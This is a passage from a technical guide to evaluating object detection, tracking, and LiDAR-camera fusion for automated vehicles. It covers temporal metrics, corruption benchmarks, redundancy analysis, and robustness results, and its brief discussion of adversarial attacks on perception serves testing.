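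False alarms persist too. In another KITTI video, the detector mistakes the combination of a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles for a vehicle in frame after frame, with a confidence of about 0.15. Motro and Ghosh show that if a tracker treats four such detections as independent evidence, it can assign a 99.8% probability to a vehicle that doesn't exist. Requiring several detections before confirming an object does little to prevent such errors.

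Mao and colleagues measured how far detectors depart from a simple model in which every object has the same chance of detection in every frame. For Faster R-CNN, the model predicts that 0.4% of objects will remain undetected for more than 100 frames, but the actual share was 3.6%. Typical examples were blurred, mostly hidden or very small in the image. Some of the excess may come from objects that are hard to detect in every frame, rather than from a miss in one frame making a miss in the next more likely. In either case, testers can't estimate the risk of a long detection gap by multiplying per-frame miss rates.

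The tester can count how often a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next, separately for each class and weather condition. Suppose rain leaves the miss rate at 10% but raises the chance that another miss follows from 50% to 80%. Recall doesn't change, but the chance of ten misses in a row rises from 0.02% to 1.3%.

### Measuring delay, gaps and flicker

Time to first detection is the time between an object's appearance and its first correct detection. *CaTDet* (2018) argues that it should be measured separately because later processing can fill a gap in the middle of a track much more easily than one at the start. Average precision barely reflects this delay. When Mao and colleagues deleted the first five detections of every object from a detector's output, mAP fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while their delay measure rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames.

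A detector can always shorten the delay by reporting more false objects. Mao and colleagues therefore measure the mean delay $\bar{D}_r$ at $R = 6$ different ratios of false positives to annotated objects, from 0.1 to 3.2. They count any delay above 30 frames as 30 and combine the results into the average delay (AD):

$$\text{AD} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\frac{1}{\bar{D}_r+1}} - 1$$

This formula gives more weight to short delays than a plain average does. For example, with two ratios whose mean delays are 4 and 19 frames, AD is 7 frames, whereas the plain average is 11.5.

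Some methods that improve mAP increase the detection delay. Combining features from several frames raised one detector's mAP from 0.642 to 0.675 but also its AD from 9.0 to 10.2 frames, because confidence in a new object built up slowly. A developer who chose between the two versions by mAP would pick the one that takes longer to detect new objects.

Average delay (AD) is useful for comparing detectors, but a manufacturer needs the distribution of delays, in seconds, at the threshold the vehicle uses. Objects that the detector never finds should be counted separately. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) assigns them a delay equal to the time they were visible, so a pedestrian who was visible for 8 frames and never detected gets a shorter delay than one detected after 20 frames.

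The starting point also matters, because annotators may mark a distant car long before the vehicle has to react to it. It is safer to record the distance at which the tracker confirms each object and compare it with the vehicle's stopping distance.

The longest gap is the longest run of frames in which the detector misses a visible object. *Following the Flow* (2026) divides this gap by the total time the object is visible. The ratio helps to compare objects, but a value of 0.1 could mean a gap of 0.2 seconds for a cyclist visible for 2 seconds, or 3 seconds for a car visible for 30. Vehicle tests should therefore report the gap in seconds.

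Flicker means rapid changes in the output while the object barely changes. A simple measure is the number of switches per second between detected and missed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a test of traffic-sign recognition on in-vehicle hardware, measures flicker in the labels with a flip rate, which resembles ImageNet-P's flip probability but compares consecutive observations of the same tracked sign. If the labels for a sign are "stop", "stop", "yield", "stop", "stop", two of the four steps are changes, so the flip rate is 50%. Like any stability measure, the flip rate should be reported with an accuracy score. For changes in the box, *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a Stability Index that covers position, size, heading and confidence.

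### Identity switches and tracking scores

An identity switch occurs when the tracker changes the ID of an object it is following, for example from 7 to 12. The new track has no history, so the prediction module must estimate the object's speed again. If two tracks swap objects, the tracker may assign a passing cyclist's speed to a parked car.

The older standard score, multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), adds identity switches (IDSW) to the missed and false detections:

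$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{FN + FP + IDSW}{\text{number of annotated boxes}}$$

Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, show that this gives detection far more weight than linking. Their alternative, higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA), combines a detection score (DetA) with an association score (AssA):

$$\text{DetA} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN+FP} \qquad \text{HOTA} = \sqrt{\text{DetA} \times \text{AssA}}$$

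For each correct detection, the evaluator compares the predicted track with the object's true track. It divides the number of frames in which the two match by the number of frames that either covers, counting a frame twice if both tracks cover it but do not match. AssA is the average of these ratios over all correct detections. The final HOTA score is an average over 19 overlap thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

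A car that is visible for 100 frames shows the difference, assuming perfect boxes and no false alarms:

| Tracker output | MOTA | DetA | AssA | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame correct, identity changes halfway | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 20 scattered frames missing, one identity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| First 20 frames missing, one identity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The identity switch barely changes MOTA but lowers HOTA sharply. Neither score distinguishes 20 scattered misses from a delay of 20 frames, so a good HOTA doesn't show that the vehicle will react in time. Luiten and colleagues suggest that linking detections across frames may matter less for driver assistance than finding every pedestrian, but they add that short-term motion prediction needs tracks that don't mix different objects. A vehicle test should therefore report delay and gaps alongside HOTA,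 and give HOTA's components separately.

### Tests on neighbouring frames and simulated gaps

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, ran an early large test of how much results vary between nearly identical frames. They took one frame from each of 3,139 videos and up to ten frames on either side (about 0.3 seconds in each direction). After reviewers removed the neighbours that looked noticeably different, the team scored each model on the remaining frame it handled worst in each video.

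The median accuracy of the classifiers dropped by 16 points on one set of videos and 10 on the other. Detectors also did much worse:

| Detector | mAP, original frames | mAP, worst neighbours | Boxes only, original | Boxes only, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 62.8 | 48.8 | 76.6 | 64.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 63.1 | 50.6 | 77.8 | 66.3 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 79.4 | 63.7 | 80.9 | 70.3 |

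The "boxes only" scores don't depend on labels and still fall by 11 to 12 points, so the detectors also misplaced or missed objects in frames that looked almost the same. Training classifiers on noisy, blurred or compressed images didn't noticeably reduce their drop, so a good single-frame corruption score is weak evidence of stability over time.

Choosing the worst of about 20 frames would lower the score of any imperfect model, but the size of the drop shows how strongly errors are correlated across neighbouring frames. A ResNet-50 classifier labelled 67.5% of the original frames correctly and 52.5% of the worst ones. If its errors had been independent across frames, the second figure would have been below 0.1%. Most errors therefore affected the original frame as well as its neighbours, but in 15% of the videos the classifier labelled the original frame correctly and mislabelled a nearly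 identical one.

The test doesn't measure how long a failure lasts or how it affects the vehicle. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) studied this in simulation by making the car ahead disappear from the perception output. On a highway, gaps of more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The crashes happened after the car reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. The figures depend on that controller, but they show that a test that stops counting when the detector recovers can miss much of the harm.

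Failures can be hard to recognise even with several frames. *TRIM* (2026) tests a monitor that uses a 3D detector's internal activations to warn of failures. When set to catch 95% of failures, the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 82.6% with one frame and 77.4% with eight. The gain is probably small because neighbouring frames contain much of the same information.

### Corruptions that stay consistent over time

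Software that corrupts each frame separately can produce a video that no camera would record. Each kind of degradation has its own behaviour over time:

| Corruption | How it should behave from frame to frame |
|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens | Stays in the same place in the image |
| Fog | Keeps a similar density, so an object gains contrast as the vehicle approaches |
| Rain and snow | Individual drops and flakes move on, with a steady speed and direction |
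| Motion blur | Follows the movement of the vehicle and of each object |
| Sensor noise | Keeps its strength, but with a new random pattern in each frame |

A video test has to reproduce how each disturbance changes over time. Suppose specks of dirt cover 10% of the image, each large enough to hide a distant pedestrian. If the software places them at random in each frame, the chance that they hide a given pedestrian in ten consecutive frames is one in ten billion, and the tracker easily bridges the shorter gaps. But real dirt stays in place, and so does the image of a pedestrian on a collision course, as long as the vehicle and the pedestrian both keep a steady speed and direction. The chance is then close to 10%. Repeating the same sensor noise in every frame would be the opposite mistake, because it would turn brief disturbances into lasting ones.

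*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) provides corrupted driving videos instead of single images. The dataset contains 10 clean clips from Michigan and 600 corrupted ones, made by applying 12 corruptions to each clean clip at five severities. The corruptions include fog, rain, snow, glare, blur and partly covered lenses. Each clip has 128 frames and lasts about 4.3 seconds. The dataset stores the corruption settings for each clip so that others can reproduce it.

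Fixed settings keep the strength of a corruption constant, but they don't guarantee realistic movement. Aher describes rain as streaks whose angle depends on motion, but doesn't specify how the streaks or snowflakes in one frame relate to those in the next. A tester should watch the clips and check the code that generates them before using the clips to measure gaps.

DRIVE-C has no annotated boxes, and Aher did not test any object detectors on it. A tester can still measure stability without annotations, because each corrupted clip lines up with its clean original pixel by pixel. Measuring correctness requires annotating only the 1,280 clean frames, since the same boxes apply to the 76,800 corrupted ones. The short clips are a more serious limit, because a tracker that keeps lost objects for 60 frames could hide a detection gap lasting almost half a clip.

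### Which detection errors mislead a tracker

Research on attacks against trackers also helps explain how ordinary detection errors affect tracking. Jia and colleagues found that making an object vanish from the detector's output for a few frames rarely affects the track, because the tracker fills the gap with predicted positions. Misplaced boxes can do more damage because the tracker uses them to update its estimate of the object's speed. A few wrong positions can push the track in the wrong direction, and the error may continue after the detector recovers. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) reports that an attack designed for trackers outperformed attacks designed for detectors.

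The same mechanism applies without an attacker. If glare shifts a car's estimated position by 30 centimetres between two consecutive frames, at 30 frames per second the car appears to move at 9 metres per second. A Kalman filter dampens a single jump, but repeated errors in one direction look like real movement. *The missing link* gives the example of an oncoming car whose bounding box is repeatedly misplaced, which leads to a wrong speed estimate and a dangerous left turn.

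A single-frame attack score can therefore overstate or understate an attack's effect on tracking. An attack may remove many detections but leave the tracks intact, or barely lower mAP but distort the tracks badly. Testers should measure the position and speed errors of the tracks directly, including for some time after the disturbance ends.

### Why frames of one clip are not independent samples

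DRIVE-C contains 78,080 frames but only ten scenes. Additional frames from the same clip mostly show the same street, light and road users.

Suppose each of the ten clean clips shows one pedestrian, and the detector finds nine of them in every frame and never finds the tenth. The detector then misses a pedestrian in 128 of 1,280 frames, or 10%. Treating the frames as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 12%. But the test covered only ten pedestrians, and one failure in ten gives an interval of 0.3% to 45%.

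The number of frames can also overstate how much data on delay a dataset provides, because each object has only one first detection. The dataset that Mao and colleagues used has about 102,000 annotated boxes but only 666 objects.

When testers divide video into training, calibration and test sets, they should keep each clip whole, and probably keep clips from the same drive together too. If they assign frames at random, near-copies of the same pedestrian end up in several sets, and the test no longer measures performance on new people and places. DRIVE-C keeps its scenes whole but puts all three night scenes in the test half, so a difference between the test and development halves may be due only to darkness.

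To estimate confidence intervals, the tester can repeatedly resample whole clips from the test set, with replacement, and recompute the score each time. The spread of these scores reflects the differences between scenes. With only ten clips, the spread is a rough estimate, so whoever decides on acceptance has to consider the number of separate drives and road users as well as the hours of video.

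## Testing LiDAR and camera-LiDAR fusion

A camera records the direction of an object but not its distance, so a vehicle with only cameras has to estimate how far away a pedestrian is. LiDAR measures the distance directly, and many automated vehicles combine the two sensors. This makes testing harder because the bounding boxes become three-dimensional, which requires new rules for what counts as a correct detection, and because the sensors can fail separately or together, or give conflicting readings.

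### Point clouds, 3D boxes and the bird's-eye view

A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection gives one point in space, and the points from one rotation form a point cloud. Many of the tests below use *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a driving dataset recorded by cars with six cameras, five radars and a 32-beam LiDAR that rotates 20 times a second. The LiDAR records at most 70,000 points per rotation, while a single camera image has 1.44 million pixels.

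The points also thin out with distance. An annotated object in nuScenes contains up to 12,000 points at 3 metres but only about 100 at 80 metres. The beams cover 40 degrees vertically, so if they are evenly spaced, they are 1.1 metres apart at 50 metres, and only one or two hit a pedestrian.

For each object, a 3D detector returns a box with a position, length, width, height and heading. In nuScenes, it must also estimate the object's velocity. Many detectors work in the bird's-eye view, a grid that represents the surroundings from above. In this view, objects keep their true size at any distance, and two cars one behind the other don't overlap as they would in a camera image.

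Because one rotation gives few points, detectors often combine several. When Caesar and colleagues gave PointPillars, a fast LiDAR detector, ten rotations instead of one, its mAP rose from 21.9 to 28.8 and its velocity error fell from 1.21 to 0.30 metres per second. But the software has to shift the older points to allow for the vehicle's own movement, and every object smears if it gets that movement wrong.

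### Matching by overlap or by distance

KITTI, an older driving dataset, extends IoU to three dimensions by dividing the volume that two boxes share by the volume they fill together. A match requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. As in images, these thresholds are very strict for small objects. For example, a box 30 cm too far to one side fails to match a pedestrian 60 cm wide.

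nuScenes instead measures the distance between the two centres on the ground. It computes AP with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and averages the results. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that this separates finding an object from estimating its exact extent, which sparse LiDAR data often can't support.

The rule for matching detections to labelled objects can change which sensor looks better. Under KITTI's rule, which requires a minimum overlap between the detected and labelled boxes, the camera detectors that Caesar and colleagues compared scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles. When the centres of the two boxes only had to be within 2 metres of each other, the camera detector MonoDIS beat both LiDAR detectors on bicycles.

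Neither rule covers everything that matters to a planner. Take a car that is 4.5 metres long, 1.9 metres wide and 1.6 metres high:

| Error in the car's box | 3D IoU | KITTI's overlap rule | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m too far forward | 0.67 | No match | Match at 1, 2 and 4 m, with a position error |
| Turned by 90 degrees | 0.27 | No match | Match at every distance, with a heading error |
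| Turned by 180 degrees | 1.00 | Match | Match at every distance, with a heading error |
| 1 m too high | 0.23 | No match | Match at every distance, with no error |
| Velocity wrong by 5 m/s | 1.00 | Match | Match at every distance, with a velocity error |

The overlap rule accepts a detected car that faces the wrong way, although the prediction module may then forecast that an oncoming car will drive away. nuScenes compares positions only on the ground plane, so a box that floats a metre above the road is not penalised. A tester who uses nuScenes should also record the height error, because a planner might treat a floating box as something to drive under. The 4-metre limit is also loose enough that it can accept a pedestrian detected on the pavement as a correct detection of one in the lane.

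### The nuScenes detection score

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with five average errors, which the evaluator computes on the objects matched within 2 metres:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Bigl[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1 - \min(1, e_k)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The errors $e_k$ cover position, size, heading, velocity and attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. In the comparison by Caesar and colleagues, PointPillars and MonoDIS had almost the same mAP but very different NDS values:

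| | PointPillars (LiDAR) | MonoDIS (camera) |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Position error | 0.52 m | 0.74 m |
| Size error (1 − IoU of aligned boxes) | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Heading error | 0.50 rad | 0.55 rad |
| Velocity error | 0.32 m/s | 1.55 m/s |
| Attribute error | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| NDS | 0.453 | 0.384 |

For MonoDIS, the calculation is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.304 + 0.26 + 0.74 + 0.45 + 0 + 0.87}{10} = 0.384$$

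MonoDIS's velocity term in the NDS is zero because the formula treats every error above 1 as 1. Its velocity error is 1.55 metres per second, and its NDS would be the same if that error rose to 10. A corruption can therefore make the velocity estimates far worse without lowering the score.

The NDS can also stay the same when a detector misses more objects. Suppose fog makes a detector miss distant objects, and its mAP falls from 0.50 to 0.40. This lowers the NDS by 0.05. But the distant objects also had the least accurate boxes, so the average errors on the remaining objects may fall. If each of the five errors falls by 0.1, the NDS returns to its original value. Robustness tests should therefore report mAP and the five errors for each class alongside the NDS.

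### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Fusion systems differ in how far they process the data from each sensor before combining them:

| Type | What the system combines | Main weakness to test |
|---|---|---|
| Early | LiDAR points and image information. The software finds the pixel that corresponds to each point and attaches what the image shows there. | An object without LiDAR points can drop out, however clear it is in the image. |
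| Intermediate | Features from two networks, often on one bird's-eye-view grid | Bad features from one sensor can spoil good ones from the other. |
| Late | Finished lists of boxes from two detectors | The merging rule has to settle every disagreement. |

Late fusion is the easiest to analyse. Suppose a camera detector and a LiDAR detector each independently miss 10% of pedestrians. If the system keeps every pedestrian that either detector reports, it misses only 1% but also keeps both detectors' false alarms. If it keeps only the pedestrians that both report, it misses 19%, and it reports none if one sensor fails.

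Early and intermediate fusion are harder to predict because the network learns during training how much weight to give each sensor. Engineers can't inspect a rule to find out how the network will behave without LiDAR, so they have to switch the LiDAR off and measure the network's performance.

### Misalignment and time offset

Two working sensors can still produce a wrong result if the software combines their data at the wrong place or time. It needs to know the camera's exact position and angle relative to the LiDAR. (Engineers call this sensor calibration, which has nothing to do with the calibration of confidence scores.)

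A small error in the angle between the LiDAR and the camera can match a distant object's points to the wrong pixels. A front camera in nuScenes spreads a view of 70 degrees over 1,600 pixels, so an error of 1 degree moves a LiDAR point by about 20 pixels near the middle of the image. A pedestrian who is 60 cm wide and 50 metres away covers only 14 pixels. All of the pedestrian's points then land on the background, and early fusion gives them the appearance of whatever is behind the pedestrian. The same error would hardly affect a car at 10 metres, so the tester has to score distant objects separately.

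Sensor misalignment is common in practice. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) mention in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* that the team behind ONCE, another driving dataset, had to realign its sensors almost every day.

A time offset between the camera and the LiDAR mainly affects moving objects. If the image is 0.1 seconds older than the point cloud, a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second appears in two places half a metre apart. Late fusion may then report two cyclists. Software can correct for the vehicle's own movement, but correcting for the cyclist's requires the cyclist's velocity. nuScenes reduces the offset by triggering each camera as the LiDAR sweeps past the centre of its view. A tester should check whether the production vehicle does the same, because if it doesn't, results on nuScenes may be too optimistic.

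### Weather has to affect both sensors

Adding fog to the images but not to the point cloud overstates how well LiDAR can compensate for the camera, because real fog affects both. In fog with a visibility of about 150 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast in the image. A laser pulse crosses the same fog twice, so if the fog weakens laser light as much as visible light, only 14% of the pulse's strength is left. Fog also reflects some pulses early, which creates points where there is no object.

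Other changes must also be consistent across the two sensors. If the tester simulates sunlight, the glare in the image and the noise in the point cloud must correspond to the same sun. If the tester deforms a truck to see whether the detector still recognises it, the truck must have the same shape for both sensors. Dong and colleagues do this by applying the same transformation to the object's points and to its part of the image.

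Their fog is less consistent because it combines a physical simulation for the LiDAR with an image effect in the style of ImageNet-C for the camera. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* that the severity levels don't correspond to physical units such as visibility, so severity 3 may mean light fog for one sensor and dense fog for the other. A better test would set one visibility in metres and derive both effects from it.

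The four causes that Becker and colleagues distinguish for camera images also help to decide which faults to test together. Environmental causes usually affect both sensors, while a sensor defect or an image-processing error affects only one. Hardware faults need closer analysis because the failure of a shared power supply or computer can disable both sensors.

### KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C

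*Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) was an early benchmark for detectors that use only LiDAR. A year later, Dong and colleagues covered LiDAR, cameras and fusion with 27 corruptions at five severities:

| Group | Corruptions | Examples | Affected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4 | Snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight | Both sensors |
| Sensor | 10 | Missing points, interference from other LiDARs, camera noise | 7 LiDAR, 3 camera |
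| Motion | 3 | Wrong correction for the vehicle's own movement, fast objects, motion blur | LiDAR, both and camera, respectively |
| Object | 8 | Missing points on one object, a deformed or rotated object | 5 LiDAR, 3 both |
| Alignment | 2 | Wrong angle or position, delayed sensor | The match between the sensors |

KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C apply the corruptions to the validation images and point clouds of the KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo datasets. KITTI-C includes only 24 of the corruptions. It leaves out sensor delays and errors in motion correction, for example, because KITTI lacks the necessary timing and position data.

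Dong and colleagues found that detectors with a higher clean score were generally more robust, as other researchers had found for camera detectors. Motion corruptions reduced performance the most. Camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to image corruptions, and fusion detectors held up better overall. However, fusion detectors that handled corrupted images well tended to handle corrupted point clouds less well. Extra training on artificially varied data improved robustness only a little.

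Some later results on nuScenes-C, which Song and colleagues list for comparison, show that camera and LiDAR detectors fail differently. Simulated snow cut the mAP of BEVFormer, a camera detector, from 41.7 to 5.7, but that of CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, only from 59.3 to 55.9. In fog, CenterPoint lost a slightly larger share of its mAP than BEVFormer. Incorrect compensation for the vehicle's own movement reduced CenterPoint's mAP to 11.0.

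The averages resemble the mPC, but each kind of detector is tested on a different set of corruptions, since camera noise doesn't affect a LiDAR-only detector. Dong and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the averages between kinds of detector. Scores from different datasets aren't comparable either. According to *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024), nuScenes-C uses mAP and NDS over ten classes, unlike KITTI-C and Waymo-C. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about late fusion, because none of the five fusion detectors tested on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C uses it.

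Among other benchmarks, Robo3D corrupts only LiDAR data, and RoboBEV covers camera-based bird's-eye-view detection. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) corrupts both camera and LiDAR data in nuScenes and provides a tool for creating the corrupted versions, so it is the most useful of the three for testing fusion.

### Whether a second sensor gives redundancy

Caesar and colleagues cite the view that a combination of sensors is both complementary and redundant. These properties conflict, because sensors are complementary if each provides something the other lacks, and redundant if either can do the job alone. For example, a LiDAR can't replace a camera for detecting things that only the camera can see.

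Bicycles are a good example. PointPillars and MonoDIS had the same overall mAP, but their scores for individual classes were far apart:

| Class | PointPillars (LiDAR), AP | MonoDIS (camera), AP |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 68.4 | 47.8 |
| Pedestrians | 59.7 | 37.0 |
| Traffic cones | 30.8 | 48.7 |
| Bicycles | 1.1 | 24.5 |

If the cameras failed, a vehicle with this LiDAR detector would miss almost all bicycles. Part of its gap with MonoDIS arises because rare classes appeared more often during MonoDIS's training. Later LiDAR detectors do better, but thin objects return few laser pulses whichever detector is used.

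Redundancy also depends on whether the sensors fail at the same time. Suppose each detector misses 5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 50% in fog, and 10% of driving takes place in fog. Each then misses 9.5% overall. Someone who assumes independent failures would conclude that both miss the same pedestrian in 0.095², or 0.9%, of cases. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, the true figure is

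$$0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.5^2 = 2.7\%$$

This is three times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the foggy tenth of the driving.

Real data on redundancy have to come from tests of the same system with one sensor, with the other, and with both. Song and colleagues provide such a comparison for RoboDistill, a fusion detector that they published in September 2026. It takes its image features from the Segment Anything Model, a large network trained on millions of varied images to outline objects. The table gives mAP on nuScenes-C, averaged over five severities. A LiDAR fault doesn't change the images, so the camera-only score stays at its clean value in those rows, and the same applies in reverse. The last column subtracts the better single sensor from the combination:

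| Fault | Camera alone | LiDAR alone | Both | Gain from fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.27 | 65.08 | 70.52 | +5.44 |
| Fog on both sensors | 51.11 | 63.91 | 68.00 | +4.09 |
| Snow on both sensors | 51.00 | 64.99 | 69.00 | +4.01 |
| Camera noise | 49.98 | 65.08 | 67.90 | +2.82 |
| LiDAR noise | 53.27 | 59.81 | 59.90 | +0.09 |
| Part of the LiDAR's view lost | 53.27 | 47.33 | 47.34 | −5.93 |
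| Wrong correction for own movement | 53.27 | 50.23 | 48.34 | −4.93 |

Fusion helped when both sensors worked, when the weather affected both moderately, and when only the camera was noisy. However, the cameras gave this system no redundancy against serious LiDAR faults. When the LiDAR lost part of its view, the combined detector scored no better than the LiDAR alone and 5.9 points worse than the cameras alone, even though the cameras still captured the objects in the missing part. When the correction for the vehicle's movement was wrong, the combined detector scored worse than either sensor alone.

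A vehicle could in principle switch to a camera-only detector in these cases, if it had one on board and a monitor that recognises the LiDAR fault. When only part of the view is missing, the best detector may differ between parts of the scene, which is another reason to score the objects in the affected area separately.

The small losses in fog and snow probably make the system look more robust than it is, because Song and colleagues trained its image part on images with the benchmark's own corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues forbid this in their benchmark. The effect seems large. RoboDistill's camera-only version kept 96% of its score in simulated snow, whereas BEVFormer kept 14%. In another experiment, on KITTI-C, this training raised the AP for cars in rain from 56.8 to 86.8. The training also included ordinary driving images, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from familiarity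 with the simulated rain.

RoboDistill handled misaligned and delayed data better than its predecessor, RoboFusion. Misaligned sensors reduced RoboDistill's mAP from 70.5 to 68.2 and RoboFusion's from 69.9 to 58.5. A delay reduced them to 59.9 and 40.9, respectively. However, RoboDistill's most accurate version processes only three frames a second on a data-centre graphics processor, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres between frames.

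### Disturbing only the cameras

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, ran a more direct test of redundancy in March 2026. They disturbed the camera images of BEVFusion, an intermediate-fusion detector, and left its LiDAR data intact. They also tested a repair method, RESBev, on BEVFusion and on the camera detector BEVFormer. The table gives the NDS on nuScenes in percent, averaged over three severities:

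| Disturbance of the cameras | BEVFormer | BEVFusion | BEVFusion with RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 70.9 | 71.7 |
| Fog | 34.8 | 52.8 | 72.0 |
| Darkness | 26.7 | 52.8 | 70.3 |
| One, two or four of the six cameras black | 29.8 | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 22.8 | 45.2 | 70.8 |

BEVFusion lost about 18 points in most cases, although its LiDAR worked perfectly. It still did better than BEVFormer, so the LiDAR helped, but fell far short of making up for the bad images. Zhuo and colleagues give no score for BEVFusion with the LiDAR alone, so a tester can't tell whether the detector merely lost the cameras' contribution or whether the bad images also interfered with its use of the LiDAR data.

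RoboDistill lost only 2.6 points of mAP to camera noise. The networks, scores and disturbances differ, and RoboDistill had trained on similar noise. Still, the contrast makes it hard to generalize about how well fusion tolerates bad images, so each system needs to be tested separately.

RESBev repairs the bird's-eye-view features before the detector uses them:

1. It takes the features from the previous moment and the vehicle's movement since then.
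2. A small network predicts what the features should look like now.
3. RESBev compares the prediction with the features from the disturbed images and adds the parts that seem reliable.

RESBev restored nearly the whole score, even on five disturbances that Zhuo and colleagues had kept out of its training, such as darkness and blacked-out cameras. Including unseen disturbances makes this a fairer test than RoboDistill's. Oddly, BEVFusion with RESBev scored slightly higher in fog (72.0) than on clean images (71.7). The difference may be due to chance, or the repaired features may depend little on the current images.

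The second possibility would be dangerous, because earlier frames don't show an object that has just appeared. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction can't include a car that suddenly drives into the scene, which is why RESBev also uses the current images. An average score barely reflects whether the detector finds such objects. If 3 of 100 objects are new and the detector misses all three, recall falls by only 3 points, but one of them may be a child stepping out between parked cars. Testers should therefore score objects that first appear during the disturbance separately.

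A longer test disturbed every frame for 50 steps and used the repaired features from each step as the history for the next. The score fell by at most about 2% between the first step and the last. However, the test used a camera-only network that marks the areas vehicles occupy, so it doesn't show how long a fusion detector would remain accurate.

### Attacks on a fusion system

The Carlini-Wagner attack in the table adversarially alters only the camera images. It could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and by less at the lower severities. It lowered BEVFusion's score from 70.9 to 45.2. An attack on the cameras can therefore do harm even when the model also uses LiDAR. An attacker only has to mislead the combined result, and the easiest way may be through the sensor that is easier to manipulate.

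With RESBev, the same detector scored 70.8 under attack. That is a complete recovery and should be tested like any other defence, but Zhuo and colleagues don't state whether they regenerated the attack with RESBev in place. If the attack targeted only the unprotected detector, an attacker who knows about RESBev could probably do more damage, for example by disturbing the earlier frames it uses.

A full test should attack the cameras alone, the LiDAR alone and both together. The joint attack should be physically possible. For example, a printed pattern changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it can't also move the LiDAR points by a metre. But an oddly shaped object on the road can affect both sensors.

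### Making the LiDAR detector more robust

A fusion system that depends this heavily on its LiDAR should benefit from a more robust LiDAR detector. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to make two such detectors more robust and less computationally demanding. They copied each training point cloud and applied one of six corruptions to the copy, such as rain, snow or missing points. They then ran seven pretrained detectors, including standard versions of the same two, on the original and the corrupted copy. The more the detectors' outputs changed, the later the pair appeared in training. They also made the two detectors' networks smaller.

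The October 2026 results for cars on KITTI, in AP, were:

| Detector and training | Clean | Corrupted | Time per point cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, original | 80.65 | 61.03 | 48.0 ms |
| PointRCNN, plain retraining on clean and corrupted data | 80.01 | 64.73 | 46.9 ms |
| PointRCNN, full method | 80.04 | 64.35 | 38.5 ms |
| SECOND, original | 81.61 | 62.17 | 12.7 ms |
| SECOND, plain retraining on clean and corrupted data | 78.02 | 67.84 | 12.7 ms |
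| SECOND, full method | 79.05 | 67.10 | 11.8 ms |

Plain retraining was slightly more robust than the full method in both cases. The method's benefit is that it reaches almost the same robustness with a smaller network, which for PointRCNN also needs less than half the memory. In a separate experiment with the full-size PointRCNN, however, the order of the training data raised the score on corrupted data from 64.9 to 67.1.

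The gains depended strongly on distance. On corrupted data from ONCE, the AP for cars changed as follows:

| Distance | PointRCNN | SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 m | 49.6 → 64.6 | 55.3 → 72.5 |
| 30 to 50 m | 17.9 → 24.4 | 31.3 → 41.9 |
| Beyond 50 m | 7.6 → 7.6 | 21.2 → 25.8 |

Training can't recover points that the sensor never received, and distant cars have few to begin with. At 100 km/h, a vehicle covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds, so a fast vehicle needs detections in the range where PointRCNN gained nothing. An average over all distances would hide the lack of improvement in that range.

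Han and colleagues trained and tested on the same six corruptions at the same severity, and they say that real bad weather remains untested. Their results are good evidence that a detector can learn to handle these corruptions, but weak evidence of how it would perform in a real snowstorm.

### A minimal test matrix

A fusion test needs to combine the state of the sensors with the conditions outside. A LiDAR failure may be harmless at noon and disastrous at night, when the cameras have little light. The following matrix is about the smallest that covers the faults above:

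| Sensor state | Clear day | Night | Fog, rain or snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both working | Baseline for all other tests | Dark images, normal point cloud | Weather of the same strength on both sensors |
| One camera lost, then all | Compare with LiDAR alone, especially for bicycles | Only with one camera lost, since darkness doesn't affect the LiDAR | LiDAR in bad weather with little or no help |
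| Part of the LiDAR's view lost, then all | Compare with cameras alone | Cameras alone in the dark, probably the hardest test | Cameras alone in bad weather |
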